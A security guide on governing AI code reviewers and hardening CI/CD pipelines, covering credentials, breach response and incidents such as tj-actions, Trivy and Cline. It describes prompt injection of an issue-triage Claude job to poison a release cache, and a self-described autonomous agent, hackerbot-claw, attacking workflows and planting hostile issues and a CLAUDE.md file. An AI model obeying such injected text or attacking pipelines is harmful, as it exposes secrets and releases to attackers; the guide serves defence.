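GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for its own developers, explains how GitLab attributes an agent's work. When a person asks an agent for a change, GitLab records the person as the merge request's author. If it recorded the service account instead, the person could approve the change they requested. Recent versions of the audit log list the service account "on behalf of" the person, so an investigator can see both.

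GitHub offers app developers a similar choice between installation tokens and user access tokens. It attributes actions taken with an installation token to the app alone. With a user access token, GitHub checks both the app's permissions and the person's, as it does for merges in CodeRabbit's Triage, and attributes the action to both. GitHub tells developers to use a user access token whenever an app acts for a person, but the vendor may then also have to store refresh tokens, which can renew that access for six months.

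An automatic review that only posts comments can reasonably use the bot's own identity, with a token for one repository. Using the author's authority would give the vendor more credentials to protect without improving the review. When an employee requests a merge or a fix, the source host should check both the bot's identity and the employee's.

### From approval to removal

Each reviewer needs a named owner, an employee who can explain why the company has it and who decides when to remove it. Kratikal, a security company, says that developers, IT and security staff are often unsure which of them should retire such an identity. The owner also needs a deputy and should hand over the role before changing jobs.

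Someone other than the person requesting the tool should approve its installation, its permissions and the repositories it can access. NHIMG's *What breaks when GitHub Apps and OAuth Apps are over-permissioned?* recommends recording who approved each app and when the approval should expire. When an approval expires, the company has to decide whether it still wants the app, even if nobody has complained about it.

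An inventory keeps these decisions in one place. An entry for a hosted reviewer might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | Two named members of the platform team |
| Purpose | Comments on pull requests, no automatic fixes |
| Credentials | The vendor's GitHub App and a token for the issue tracker |
| Repositories | 15 selected ones |
| Permissions granted | Read contents, write to pull requests and issues |
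| Permissions used | The same, except for issues |
| Approval | Head of security, until 1 June 2027 |
| How to stop it | Suspend the app and revoke the issue tracker token |

The owner can raise the mismatch over issues with the vendor. The company should build the inventory from the source host's own lists of apps and tokens, because asking teams what they use will miss tools that nobody approved. BlueFlag found unapproved agents in 83% of the organisations it measured.

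When a vendor asks for more access, the owner should find out which feature needs it and whether the company will use that feature. Clicking "accept" just to clear the notification may give a bot that comments on code the ability to edit pipelines. The old permissions stay in force until the owner accepts, so there is no need to hurry. NHIMG recommends a fresh approval after any significant change.

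The logs should show whether the bot or a person acted, which is a good reason to give each product its own account and not connect a review bot with an employee's personal token. GitLab's developer guide warns that if features share a service account, the same user may appear to have created and reviewed a merge request.

The company also has to know what each log leaves out. On GitLab, a project's member list shows whether a service account could open the project, but not whether it did. The audit events for API requests don't include clones, so an investigator has to look for those in the pipeline job's log. The company should copy its logs to a separate system, because both Gheist and wfx-loot deleted the records of their pipeline runs.

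**Alerts.** A reviewer's normal work is repetitive enough to make some events suspicious:

- It clones a repository where no pull request has opened or changed.
- It clones many repositories within a few minutes.
- It pushes code, although the company uses it only for comments.
- Its credential works from an unfamiliar network.
- It deletes pipeline runs or their logs.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, recommends watching which program sent a request, what type of token it used, which network it came from and what it tried to do. The network is especially useful for monitoring a hosted reviewer, because someone using the vendor's stolen key appears in the logs as the same app.

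An early alert may come before most of the damage is done. CraftedSignal's *Coordinated Campaign Exploiting Compromised GitHub Personal Access Tokens* (2026) describes attackers who mapped the repositories and tested their access on a small scale before cloning in bulk. Other attacks leave less time. Gheist's tool, for example, deleted each run seconds after collecting the secrets. For a reviewer that only comments, it makes sense to suspend the app automatically after an unexpected push, since a false alarm would only delay a few reviews. A spike in cloning is weaker evidence of an attack, because the vendor may just be rebuilding its search index.

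**Rotation** means replacing a credential on a schedule, whether or not anyone has stolen it. The customer can rotate its model key and any tokens it created, but only the vendor can rotate the key of a hosted app. Replacing a credential every 90 days helps against an attacker who buys it months after the theft, but does little against a thief who uses it within hours. Credentials that expire within an hour are better where the product supports them.

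**Removal.** Cancelling the subscription may not end the vendor's access. The owner should uninstall the app, revoke its tokens and model keys, delete its workflow files and pipeline secrets, and take it off any list of accounts that can bypass branch protection. If merging requires the reviewer's check, the owner should remove that requirement too, or pull requests will stay blocked. The vendor may still hold an index of the code, which the company should ask it to delete.

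### On the day a vendor reports a breach

A theft of the vendor's app key can expose every customer, so a company shouldn't wait for proof that the attacker chose it. It should take these steps in order:

1. **Stop the access.** Suspend the app, which blocks it without erasing its settings. If the reviewer runs in the company's own pipeline, disable the workflow and revoke the model key. Employees can review changes in the meantime.
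2. **Save the logs.** Copy the source host's audit log, the pipeline logs and the cloud provider's logs before they expire or an intruder deletes them.
3. **Work out the exposure.** Use the inventory to list what the reviewer could read or change. Count from the earliest date on which the attacker could have had access, which may be well before the vendor noticed.
4. **Replace exposed credentials.** Start with those that can publish software or reach production. Include keys in old commits and any tokens the vendor held for other services. If the reviewer could change code, include every secret that a pipeline job could have received.
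5. **Look for what the attacker left behind.** Check for new branches, workflow files, tags, releases and cloud permissions.
6. **Check recent releases.** Rebuild any version that may contain the attacker's changes, using code that an employee has checked.
7. **Tell the people affected.** Contracts and laws may set deadlines for informing customers or regulators.
8. **Decide whether to reconnect.** Treat this as a new installation, with a new approval.

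The access has to stop before anyone replaces the credentials, or the intruder may collect the new ones too. Saving the logs should delay the replacements by only minutes.

Deleting the attacker's branches doesn't undo the exposure. Wiz advised victims of the Gheist campaign to replace every secret available to an affected repository and revoke the tokens used to push the malicious commits (Zorz, 2026, *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*).

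Replacing secrets isn't always enough either. The wfx-loot attacker changed settings in victims' Amazon and Microsoft cloud accounts that could let the attacker back in even after every secret had been replaced. Someone has to find and remove those changes in each account. The attacker also removed most traces of the attack within a minute, and often the only sign left on GitHub was a missing number in the list of pipeline runs.

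Before reconnecting, the company should ask the vendor what failed and whether it has deleted the old app key, not just generated a new one.

### What OWASP and NIST recommend

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a list of the ten main risks of non-human identities in January 2025. It ranked them by how easily attackers can exploit them, how common they are, how hard they are to detect and how much harm they do, according to Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?* The risk names below come from NHI Mgmt Group's *The OWASP Non-Human Identity (NHI) Top-10 Risks* (2025).

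| OWASP's rank and risk | How it could arise with an AI reviewer |
|---|---|
| 1. Improper offboarding | A trial ends, but the app stays installed |
| 2. Secret leakage | The reviewer prints its token in a comment |
| 3. Vulnerable third-party identities | An attacker steals the vendor's app key |
| 4. Insecure authentication | The company connects the reviewer with a classic personal token |
| 5. Overprivileged identities | A bot that only comments can push code |
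| 6. Insecure cloud deployment configurations | A cloud role accepts pipeline jobs from any branch |
| 7. Long-lived secrets | The model key has no expiry date |
| 8. Environment isolation | A test server's key also works in production |
| 9. Reuse of identities | Two tools share one bot account |
| 10. Human use of these identities | An employee uses the bot's token to avoid a restriction |

OWASP's top risk is also one of the easiest to fix, since a company can uninstall an unused app without affecting anyone's work. The list works well as a checklist, but it covers non-human identities in general. An AI reviewer is unusual because an outsider can steer it through text, and the list has no separate entry for that kind of identity.

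The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline it in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February draft that doesn't yet recommend specific controls. The draft's questions include how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

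The draft shows that NIST considers it important for access systems to tell agents from people and for logs to link an agent's actions to its identity. When an agent acts for someone, a record should connect the two, much as GitLab's composite identity does. Booth and colleagues also propose tracking where an agent's input came from, so that a company could consider the source when deciding what the agent may do. That would help with a reviewer, whose input may include a stranger's bug report.

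NIST lists software development and deployment among its possible use cases. It plans to address agents inside an enterprise first and external agents from untrusted sources later, so its first guidance may fit a reviewer running in the customer's own pipeline better than one hosted by a vendor.

The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November. NIST was then still planning the project, which is meant to demonstrate these methods with commercially available products. Separately, NIST has proposed versions of its general security-control catalogue for single-agent and multi-agent AI systems.

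## Rules for third-party automation in pipelines

An AI reviewer is seldom the only outside program in a company's pipeline. A typical job also runs ready-made components that copy the code, list the changed files or scan for vulnerabilities, and many of these are maintained by people outside the company. Each component runs on the same machine as the rest of the job, so it can usually reach the same credentials. Carefully limiting the reviewer's permissions does little good if a component in the previous step leaks the model's API key.

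Attackers have broken into pipelines through such tools several times since early 2025. Each case suggests a rule, but no single rule would have stopped all the attacks.

### A component that changed without notice

In March 2025 an attacker took over tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Actions component that lists the files a pull request changes. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to Gil, Hahami and colleagues in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

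A workflow usually refers to a component by a tag, such as `v4`. Anyone who can write to the component's repository can move the tag to a different commit, and workflows that use the tag run the new code the next time they start. In the attack on changed-files, the attacker moved the component's existing tags to a malicious commit, which copied secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the job's log.

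The trust boundary failed between the component's repository and its users' pipelines. Even users who had reviewed the component before adopting it ran whatever code the tag pointed to that day.

SecurityWeek reported that roughly 160,000 projects depended on the component directly or indirectly, but only 218 repositories exposed secrets. Strangers can read the logs of public repositories but not private ones, so companies with private code probably suffered less from this attack. They were lucky, because the same code could have sent the secrets elsewhere.

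The remedy is to pin the component, which means referring to it by its full commit hash, an identifier calculated from the commit's contents. Nobody can alter the code without changing the hash, so moving a tag has no effect on a pinned workflow. Pinning changed-files before the attack would have protected its users.

### What pinning leaves open

Pinning would probably not have protected tj-actions. The project's pipeline ran another of its components, which ran one from a project called reviewdog, and the attacker had already moved reviewdog's tags. A workflow can pin the components it names, but each component's author decides whether to pin the others it uses. Nesbitt (2025) points out that ordinary package managers can list everything a project depends on, while users of GitHub Actions have to read each component's source to find out.

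A hash can also point to code from outside the project, because GitHub makes a fork's commits reachable through the original repository. A hostile commit can then appear to belong to a trusted project. Attackers used this against the vulnerability scanner Trivy in March 2026. They changed its release workflow to pin GitHub's checkout step to a forged commit, according to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026). The change looked like a security improvement. Whoever approves a pinned version should confirm that the commit is part of the project's own history.

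Pinned workflows also miss automatic fixes, such as the block on fork code that GitHub added to older versions of its checkout step, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. A company that pins its components therefore needs a tool that proposes updates, but the tool should wait before proposing a new version. Since July, GitHub's Dependabot has waited until a version is at least three days old, except for security fixes (GitHub, 2026). Trivy's tampered component was in circulation for about 12 hours, so a three-day wait would have been long enough to avoid it.

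Pinning covers only the component's own files. If the component downloads another program each time it runs, the company has to pin that program's version too. This mattered in the Trivy attack because the attacker published a malicious version of the scanner as well as tampering with the component that runs it.

GitHub's "Immutable" badge is not a substitute for checking the hash. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the badge appeared beside Trivy's altered tags. The attacker may have moved the tags before publishing immutable releases, which would have locked the malicious versions in place. One tag was not altered. Aqua, which maintains Trivy, attributes this in one part of the post to the immutable releases feature and in another to the tag already pointing to the commit the attacker was building on.

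### An AI job that shared a cache with the release

Cline's workflow for sorting new issues, added in December 2025, shows how a job with few permissions can still endanger a release. Anyone could start it by opening an issue, and Claude, which did the sorting, could run shell commands. On the repository itself, the job could only read code and write to issues, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). An administrator who checked only those permissions would have found little wrong.

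But the job shared a cache with the nightly release. A cache keeps files such as downloaded packages between pipeline runs so that jobs don't have to fetch them again. Willison (2026) notes that both jobs stored their packages under the same name. Someone who steered Claude into running commands could plant altered files in the cache, and the release job would later load them on a machine that held Cline's publishing keys. The trust boundary failed between the cache and the release job, which loaded files that a less trusted job could replace.

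On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users hadn't asked for, and stayed available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code in the package and no other unauthorised releases. The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have reached the key, but doesn't establish how this one did.

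Cline had two chances to prevent the release. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline did nothing until Khan published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff thought they had finished because the npm page they checked showed no active tokens. The exposed token kept working for another eight days. Cline now tests whether an old key still works instead of relying on a dashboard, and that check alone would have prevented the February release.

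GitHub has since partly separated the caches. Its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that jobs running from the default branch can no longer write to that branch's cache if people outside the project can start them. Under this rule, Cline's sorting job could have read the shared packages but not replaced them.

The rule depends on who can start a job, though, regardless of whose text the job reads. An agent that reads customers' bug reports on a nightly schedule therefore keeps write access to the cache. GitHub has also added a `cache-mode` setting, which limits cache access for a single workflow or job. A company should use it on any job in which a model reads outside text. For releases, Cline went further and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing keys. Those builds take longer, but the delay is usually acceptable for a nightly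 release.

### One token in 33 workflows

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for badly configured workflows and attacked them. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) lists seven targets, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog, and reports that the attacker ran code in at least four of them. While the campaign was still under way, the Open Source Security Foundation warned of it in an advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026).

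One target was awesome-go, a popular list of Go software. Its workflow for checking pull request quality used the `pull_request_target` trigger and ran the fork's code. The job token could also change the repository's code, which a quality check doesn't need to do. After several failures, the attacker sent the token to an outside server. A read-only token would have been almost worthless to the attacker, since anyone can read a public repository.

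Trivy made the same mistake with its trigger, but its job could also reach a personal access token belonging to aqua-bot, the project's automation account. At least 33 workflows used that token, according to BoostSecurity, and it could write to several of the organisation's repositories. Sharma attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw. BoostSecurity thinks a different account stole the token on 27 February and hackerbot-claw used it the next day. An intruder then made the main repository private, put an empty one in its place and deleted years of releases.

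Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The official vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), says the replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a working token could have stolen the new secrets. BoostSecurity suspects that Aqua never replaced the original token.

On 19 March an attacker who still had access moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's GitHub component and published a malicious version of the scanner. The altered component stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw normal results. Aqua contained the attack in about three hours, but three days later the attacker returned and published more malicious versions. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) reports that researchers later estimated the exposed credentials in the hundreds of thousands, and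 that authorities arrested two people in August.

If Aqua had revoked every exposed credential before issuing any new ones, the March attack would probably have failed. But this is hard when 33 workflows depend on one token, because revoking it stops them all at once. If each workflow had used its own narrow credential, the first theft would have exposed much less, and Aqua could have responded faster.

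Someone could also have found the faulty workflow in time. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged it on 29 November 2025, three months before the theft.

### What held at Datadog

Hackerbot-claw also ran code in one of Datadog's pipelines, but gained little. The workflow inserted the names of changed files into a command, and the attacker put code in a file name. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) reports that the attacker pushed a new branch containing a harmless commit. The job token had write access to code and pull requests because the workflow updated files and posted comments.

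Several limits kept the damage small:

- Rules across the whole organisation require a pull request for any change to a default branch, so the attacker could not alter the main code.
- Other rules restrict who can create or move tags. The same restriction on Trivy's component could have stopped the March attack, unless aqua-bot was exempt from it.
- Datadog doesn't let pipeline jobs create or approve pull requests, so the stolen authority could not approve the attacker's own change.
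- The job had no critical secrets.

All of these limits work even if nobody notices the attack. Datadog's AI system, which screens pull requests for malicious code, raised an alert 33 seconds after the first pull request opened, but the attacker's command had run 16 seconds before that. The command failed, but the attacker tried again 18 minutes later and succeeded because the workflow was still enabled. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

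The same attacker posted two issues aimed at a Claude job that assigns issues to teams in Datadog's main repository. Claude refused both times. According to Hamsen and colleagues, a successful attack still couldn't have reached sensitive secrets or changed any code. Sharma describes a similar result at another target, ambient-code, where the attacker replaced the CLAUDE.md file. Claude refused to follow the new version, and it also wasn't allowed to run any commands for editing or committing files.

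Datadog sells security monitoring and is describing its own success, but it admits that an attacker exploited one of its workflows. The post offers a sample workflow as good practice, but that workflow refers to Anthropic's component and GitHub's checkout step by tag. Anyone who copies it is relying on the kind of reference that failed in the tj-actions and Trivy attacks.

### Which rule would have stopped which attack

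The table covers the leak of secrets from users of tj-actions, the unauthorised Cline release, the theft of awesome-go's job token and the first theft of Trivy's token.

| Rule | tj-actions | Cline | awesome-go | Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin components to exact commits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Make job tokens read-only by default | No | No | Yes | No |
| Give each secret to one job or environment | Mostly | No | No | Yes |
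| Replace stored keys with short-lived credentials | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Separate caches and runners for untrusted work | No | Yes | No | No |
| Limit outgoing connections | Not reliably | Unclear | Partly | Probably |
| Require a person to approve releases | No | Yes | No | No |

Read-only tokens would have helped in only one of the four cases, but they take almost no effort to adopt. GitHub made them the default for new organisations in February 2023 but did not change the setting for existing ones (GitHub, 2023). A company that joined GitHub before then may still give every job a token that can change code, unless an administrator has switched the setting. The workflow file can grant more access to any job that needs it.

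### Binding secrets to one job

Many workflows pass a secret to only one step, but other steps in the same job may still be able to read it. In the tj-actions and Trivy attacks, hostile code read the runner's memory, which can contain secrets meant for other steps in the job. Each job runs on a separate machine, at least on GitHub's temporary runners, so a company should put the components it trusts least in jobs that receive no secrets. For example, a component that lists changed files doesn't need any secrets.

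GitHub can also restrict secrets through environments, which are named sets of secrets with rules about who can use them. A job gets the secrets only if it names the environment and satisfies the rules, for instance by running on the main branch. In late 2025, GitHub changed the check for pull requests to use the reference the job actually runs on, so someone opening a pull request can no longer qualify by giving a branch an approved name.

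In the December attack on HashiCorp, the intruder could reach release credentials just by pushing new branches. A rule limiting those credentials to the main branch would have blocked that route.

### Replacing stored keys

A job often doesn't need a stored key. It can instead request a signed statement of its identity from GitHub, including its repository and branch. The cloud provider checks the signature, compares the details with a list of permitted jobs and issues a credential that soon expires. Cline now publishes to npm this way, so there is no long-lived npm token to steal.

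The same method works for access to GitHub itself. Datadog runs a service that exchanges a job's identity for a short-lived GitHub token with only the permissions the task needs. Such a service could have replaced aqua-bot's token in Trivy's 33 workflows. A stolen token would then have expired soon and allowed only what its task required, and nobody would have spent days replacing aqua-bot's token.

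Issuing cloud credentials only to approved jobs doesn't help against hostile code already running in one of those jobs, because that code can request a credential as easily as the legitimate steps can. The cloud provider's list of approved jobs also has to be specific. If it allows any branch in the repository, anyone who can push a branch can get production access.

### Separating runners

On GitHub's temporary runners, the malware in Trivy searched memory for the current job's secrets. On companies' own machines, it searched more than 50 places for cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A machine that has handled many jobs may have accumulated all of these.

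AI reviews and checks on pull requests should run on temporary machines that start empty, and deployments should run on separate machines. A company that hosts its own runners to save money can still do this if it rebuilds the machine after each job.

### Limiting outgoing connections

GitHub's ordinary runners can connect to any address on the internet. In most of these attacks, the code sent what it stole to a server the pipeline had no reason to contact. Trivy's March malware used an address that differed from Aqua's real one by two swapped letters. A person might overlook that in a log, but a list of permitted addresses would have blocked it.

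Attackers can get around a list of allowed connections. The tj-actions code put the secrets in the job's log, which the runner has to send to GitHub anyway. If its first connection failed, Trivy's malware would create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there. Few pipelines can block GitHub, but according to Aqua Security, the fallback in the GitHub component needed a user's personal token and would have failed with an ordinary job token. A company that limits connections and keeps personal tokens out of its pipelines would have stopped both the first connection and this fallback.

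Companies that want to block connections today need their own network controls or a separate product. StepSecurity, where Sharma works, sells such a product, and Sharma's account of the campaign repeatedly advertises it. But the company has a good record here, since its researchers detected the tj-actions attack.

### Requiring approval for releases

npm introduced staged publishing in May 2026. A pipeline can upload a new version, but users can't install it until a person approves it with a second factor. Someone with Cline's stolen token could then have submitted the unauthorised version but not released it. Projects have to turn this on themselves.

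A release needs approval before other companies' automation acts on it. When the malicious version of Trivy appeared, a bot at Homebrew, a popular software installer for Macs, opened a pull request to include it. The automatic tests, which checked that the program ran, all passed, and Homebrew merged the change about 90 minutes later without human review.

A person who approves every release out of habit adds little protection. The approver should compare the version with the last one and confirm that its commit is on the main branch. The branch check would have exposed the problem in Trivy's case, because the release came from a commit that was not on any branch.

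### What the public guidance adds

These rules are not new. The OWASP *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* dates from 2022, and CISA and the National Security Agency published *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* in June 2023. Between them they cover nearly everything in the table of rules:

| Rule | OWASP risk | Closest advice from CISA and NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Pin components | Dependency chain abuse | Restrict untrusted libraries and tools |
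| Read-only job tokens | Insufficient pipeline-based access controls | Apply least privilege to pipeline access |
| Secrets for one job | Insufficient pipeline-based access controls | Secure secrets |
| Short-lived credentials | Insufficient credential hygiene | Minimise long-term credentials |
| Separate caches and runners | Insufficient pipeline-based access controls | Remove temporary resources after use |
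| Limited connections | Insufficient pipeline-based access controls | Segment networks and filter traffic |
| Approval of releases | Insufficient flow control | Require two people for code updates |

The match is weakest for caches, which the joint guidance doesn't treat as a boundary between jobs. OWASP calls what happened at awesome-go and Trivy "poisoned pipeline execution", in which an attacker changes files that a pipeline uses so that it runs hostile code. Another OWASP risk, ungoverned use of third-party services, applies when a company has lost track of which apps can read its code, such as a forgotten AI reviewer.

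NIST's SP 800-204D, from February 2024, recommends that a pipeline produce signed records of the build environment, the build process, the input materials and the resulting software. Customers can check these records before installing the software. The records would have helped with the unauthorised Cline release, because the attacker published it directly with a stolen token and could not have produced a valid record from Cline's pipeline.

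These records would have helped much less with Trivy. They would have been genuine, because the attacker got Aqua's real release pipeline to build the hostile version. They would have named the forged commit, but a customer would have had to look up that commit to see that anything was wrong.

All of this guidance predates the widespread use of AI agents in pipelines, and it mostly assumes that an outsider has to get code into a job to control it. Cline's post-mortem says that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is a little too strong, since a model may refuse, but it is a sensible assumption when choosing a job's permissions, and the older rules work well under it. A company can consider what a stranger could do with a command line on that runner, and remove whatever would make unacceptable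 actions possible.

### How much of GitHub's roadmap has arrived

In March 2026, a week after the second Trivy attack, GitHub (2026) published a plan for making Actions safer. By October it had delivered one of the main features in full:

| Feature | GitHub's target | Status by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who and what can start workflows | General release in about six months | Generally available |
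| A lock file that pins every component, including nested ones | Preview in three to six months | Not announced |
| Secrets tied to chosen branches, environments or workflows | Preview in three to six months | Not announced |
| Managing secrets as a separate permission from writing code | General release in three to six months | Not announced |
| A near-live feed of pipeline activity | Preview in three to six months | Not announced |
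| A network firewall for GitHub's runners | Public preview in six to nine months | Technical preview that only records connections |

The lock file is the most important of the missing features, because it would close the gap that let the attacker into tj-actions. It would record the exact commit of each component and of everything that component uses, and the job would not start if anything didn't match. Until it is available, a company has to trace nested components by hand or avoid components that have them.

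The firewall will eventually block connections as well as record them. GitHub plans to run it outside the runner's virtual machine, so that an intruder with full control of the machine can't turn it off. A company can use the present version to see which addresses its pipelines normally contact, which it will need to know to write a list of permitted addresses.

The rules on who can start workflows are particularly useful for AI reviewers. By default, anyone with write access to a repository can start its pipelines. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) describes how the new rules separate write access from permission to start pipelines. According to GitHub, the rules can name individual apps, including Copilot, so a company could let a review bot push fixes to a branch without letting it start any pipeline. Someone who stole the bot's token could then no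 longer use a new branch to collect pipeline secrets. The drawback is that tests wouldn't run on the bot's fixes until an employee started them, which is probably acceptable for a few fixes a day.

GitHub also shipped useful changes that weren't on the March list, including the cache restrictions and the safer checkout step. Owners can turn off the checkout protection, but the option has "unsafe" in its name, so a reviewer can easily spot it in a pull request.

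### What private repositories don't get

Some of GitHub's automatic protections cover only public repositories, where strangers can open pull requests. A company with private code has to replace them itself:

- The default block on `pull_request_target` and the automatic hold on suspicious pipeline runs are both missing. An administrator can write a rule to replace the block, and try it in GitHub's evaluate mode first to see which workflows it would stop.
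- CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, checks workflow files for dangerous patterns. It is free for public repositories, but private ones need a paid licence. Free scanners such as zizmor, which Datadog recommends, find many of the same mistakes.
- GitHub has long reserved required approval for environments in private repositories for its Enterprise plan. A smaller company that wants a person to approve releases should check whether its plan includes this, and use the package registry's own approval step if it doesn't.

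The gap is understandable, since few strangers can reach a private repository. But attackers can get in with stolen tokens, as in the Gheist campaign, and a hostile component runs just as well in a private pipeline as in a public one.
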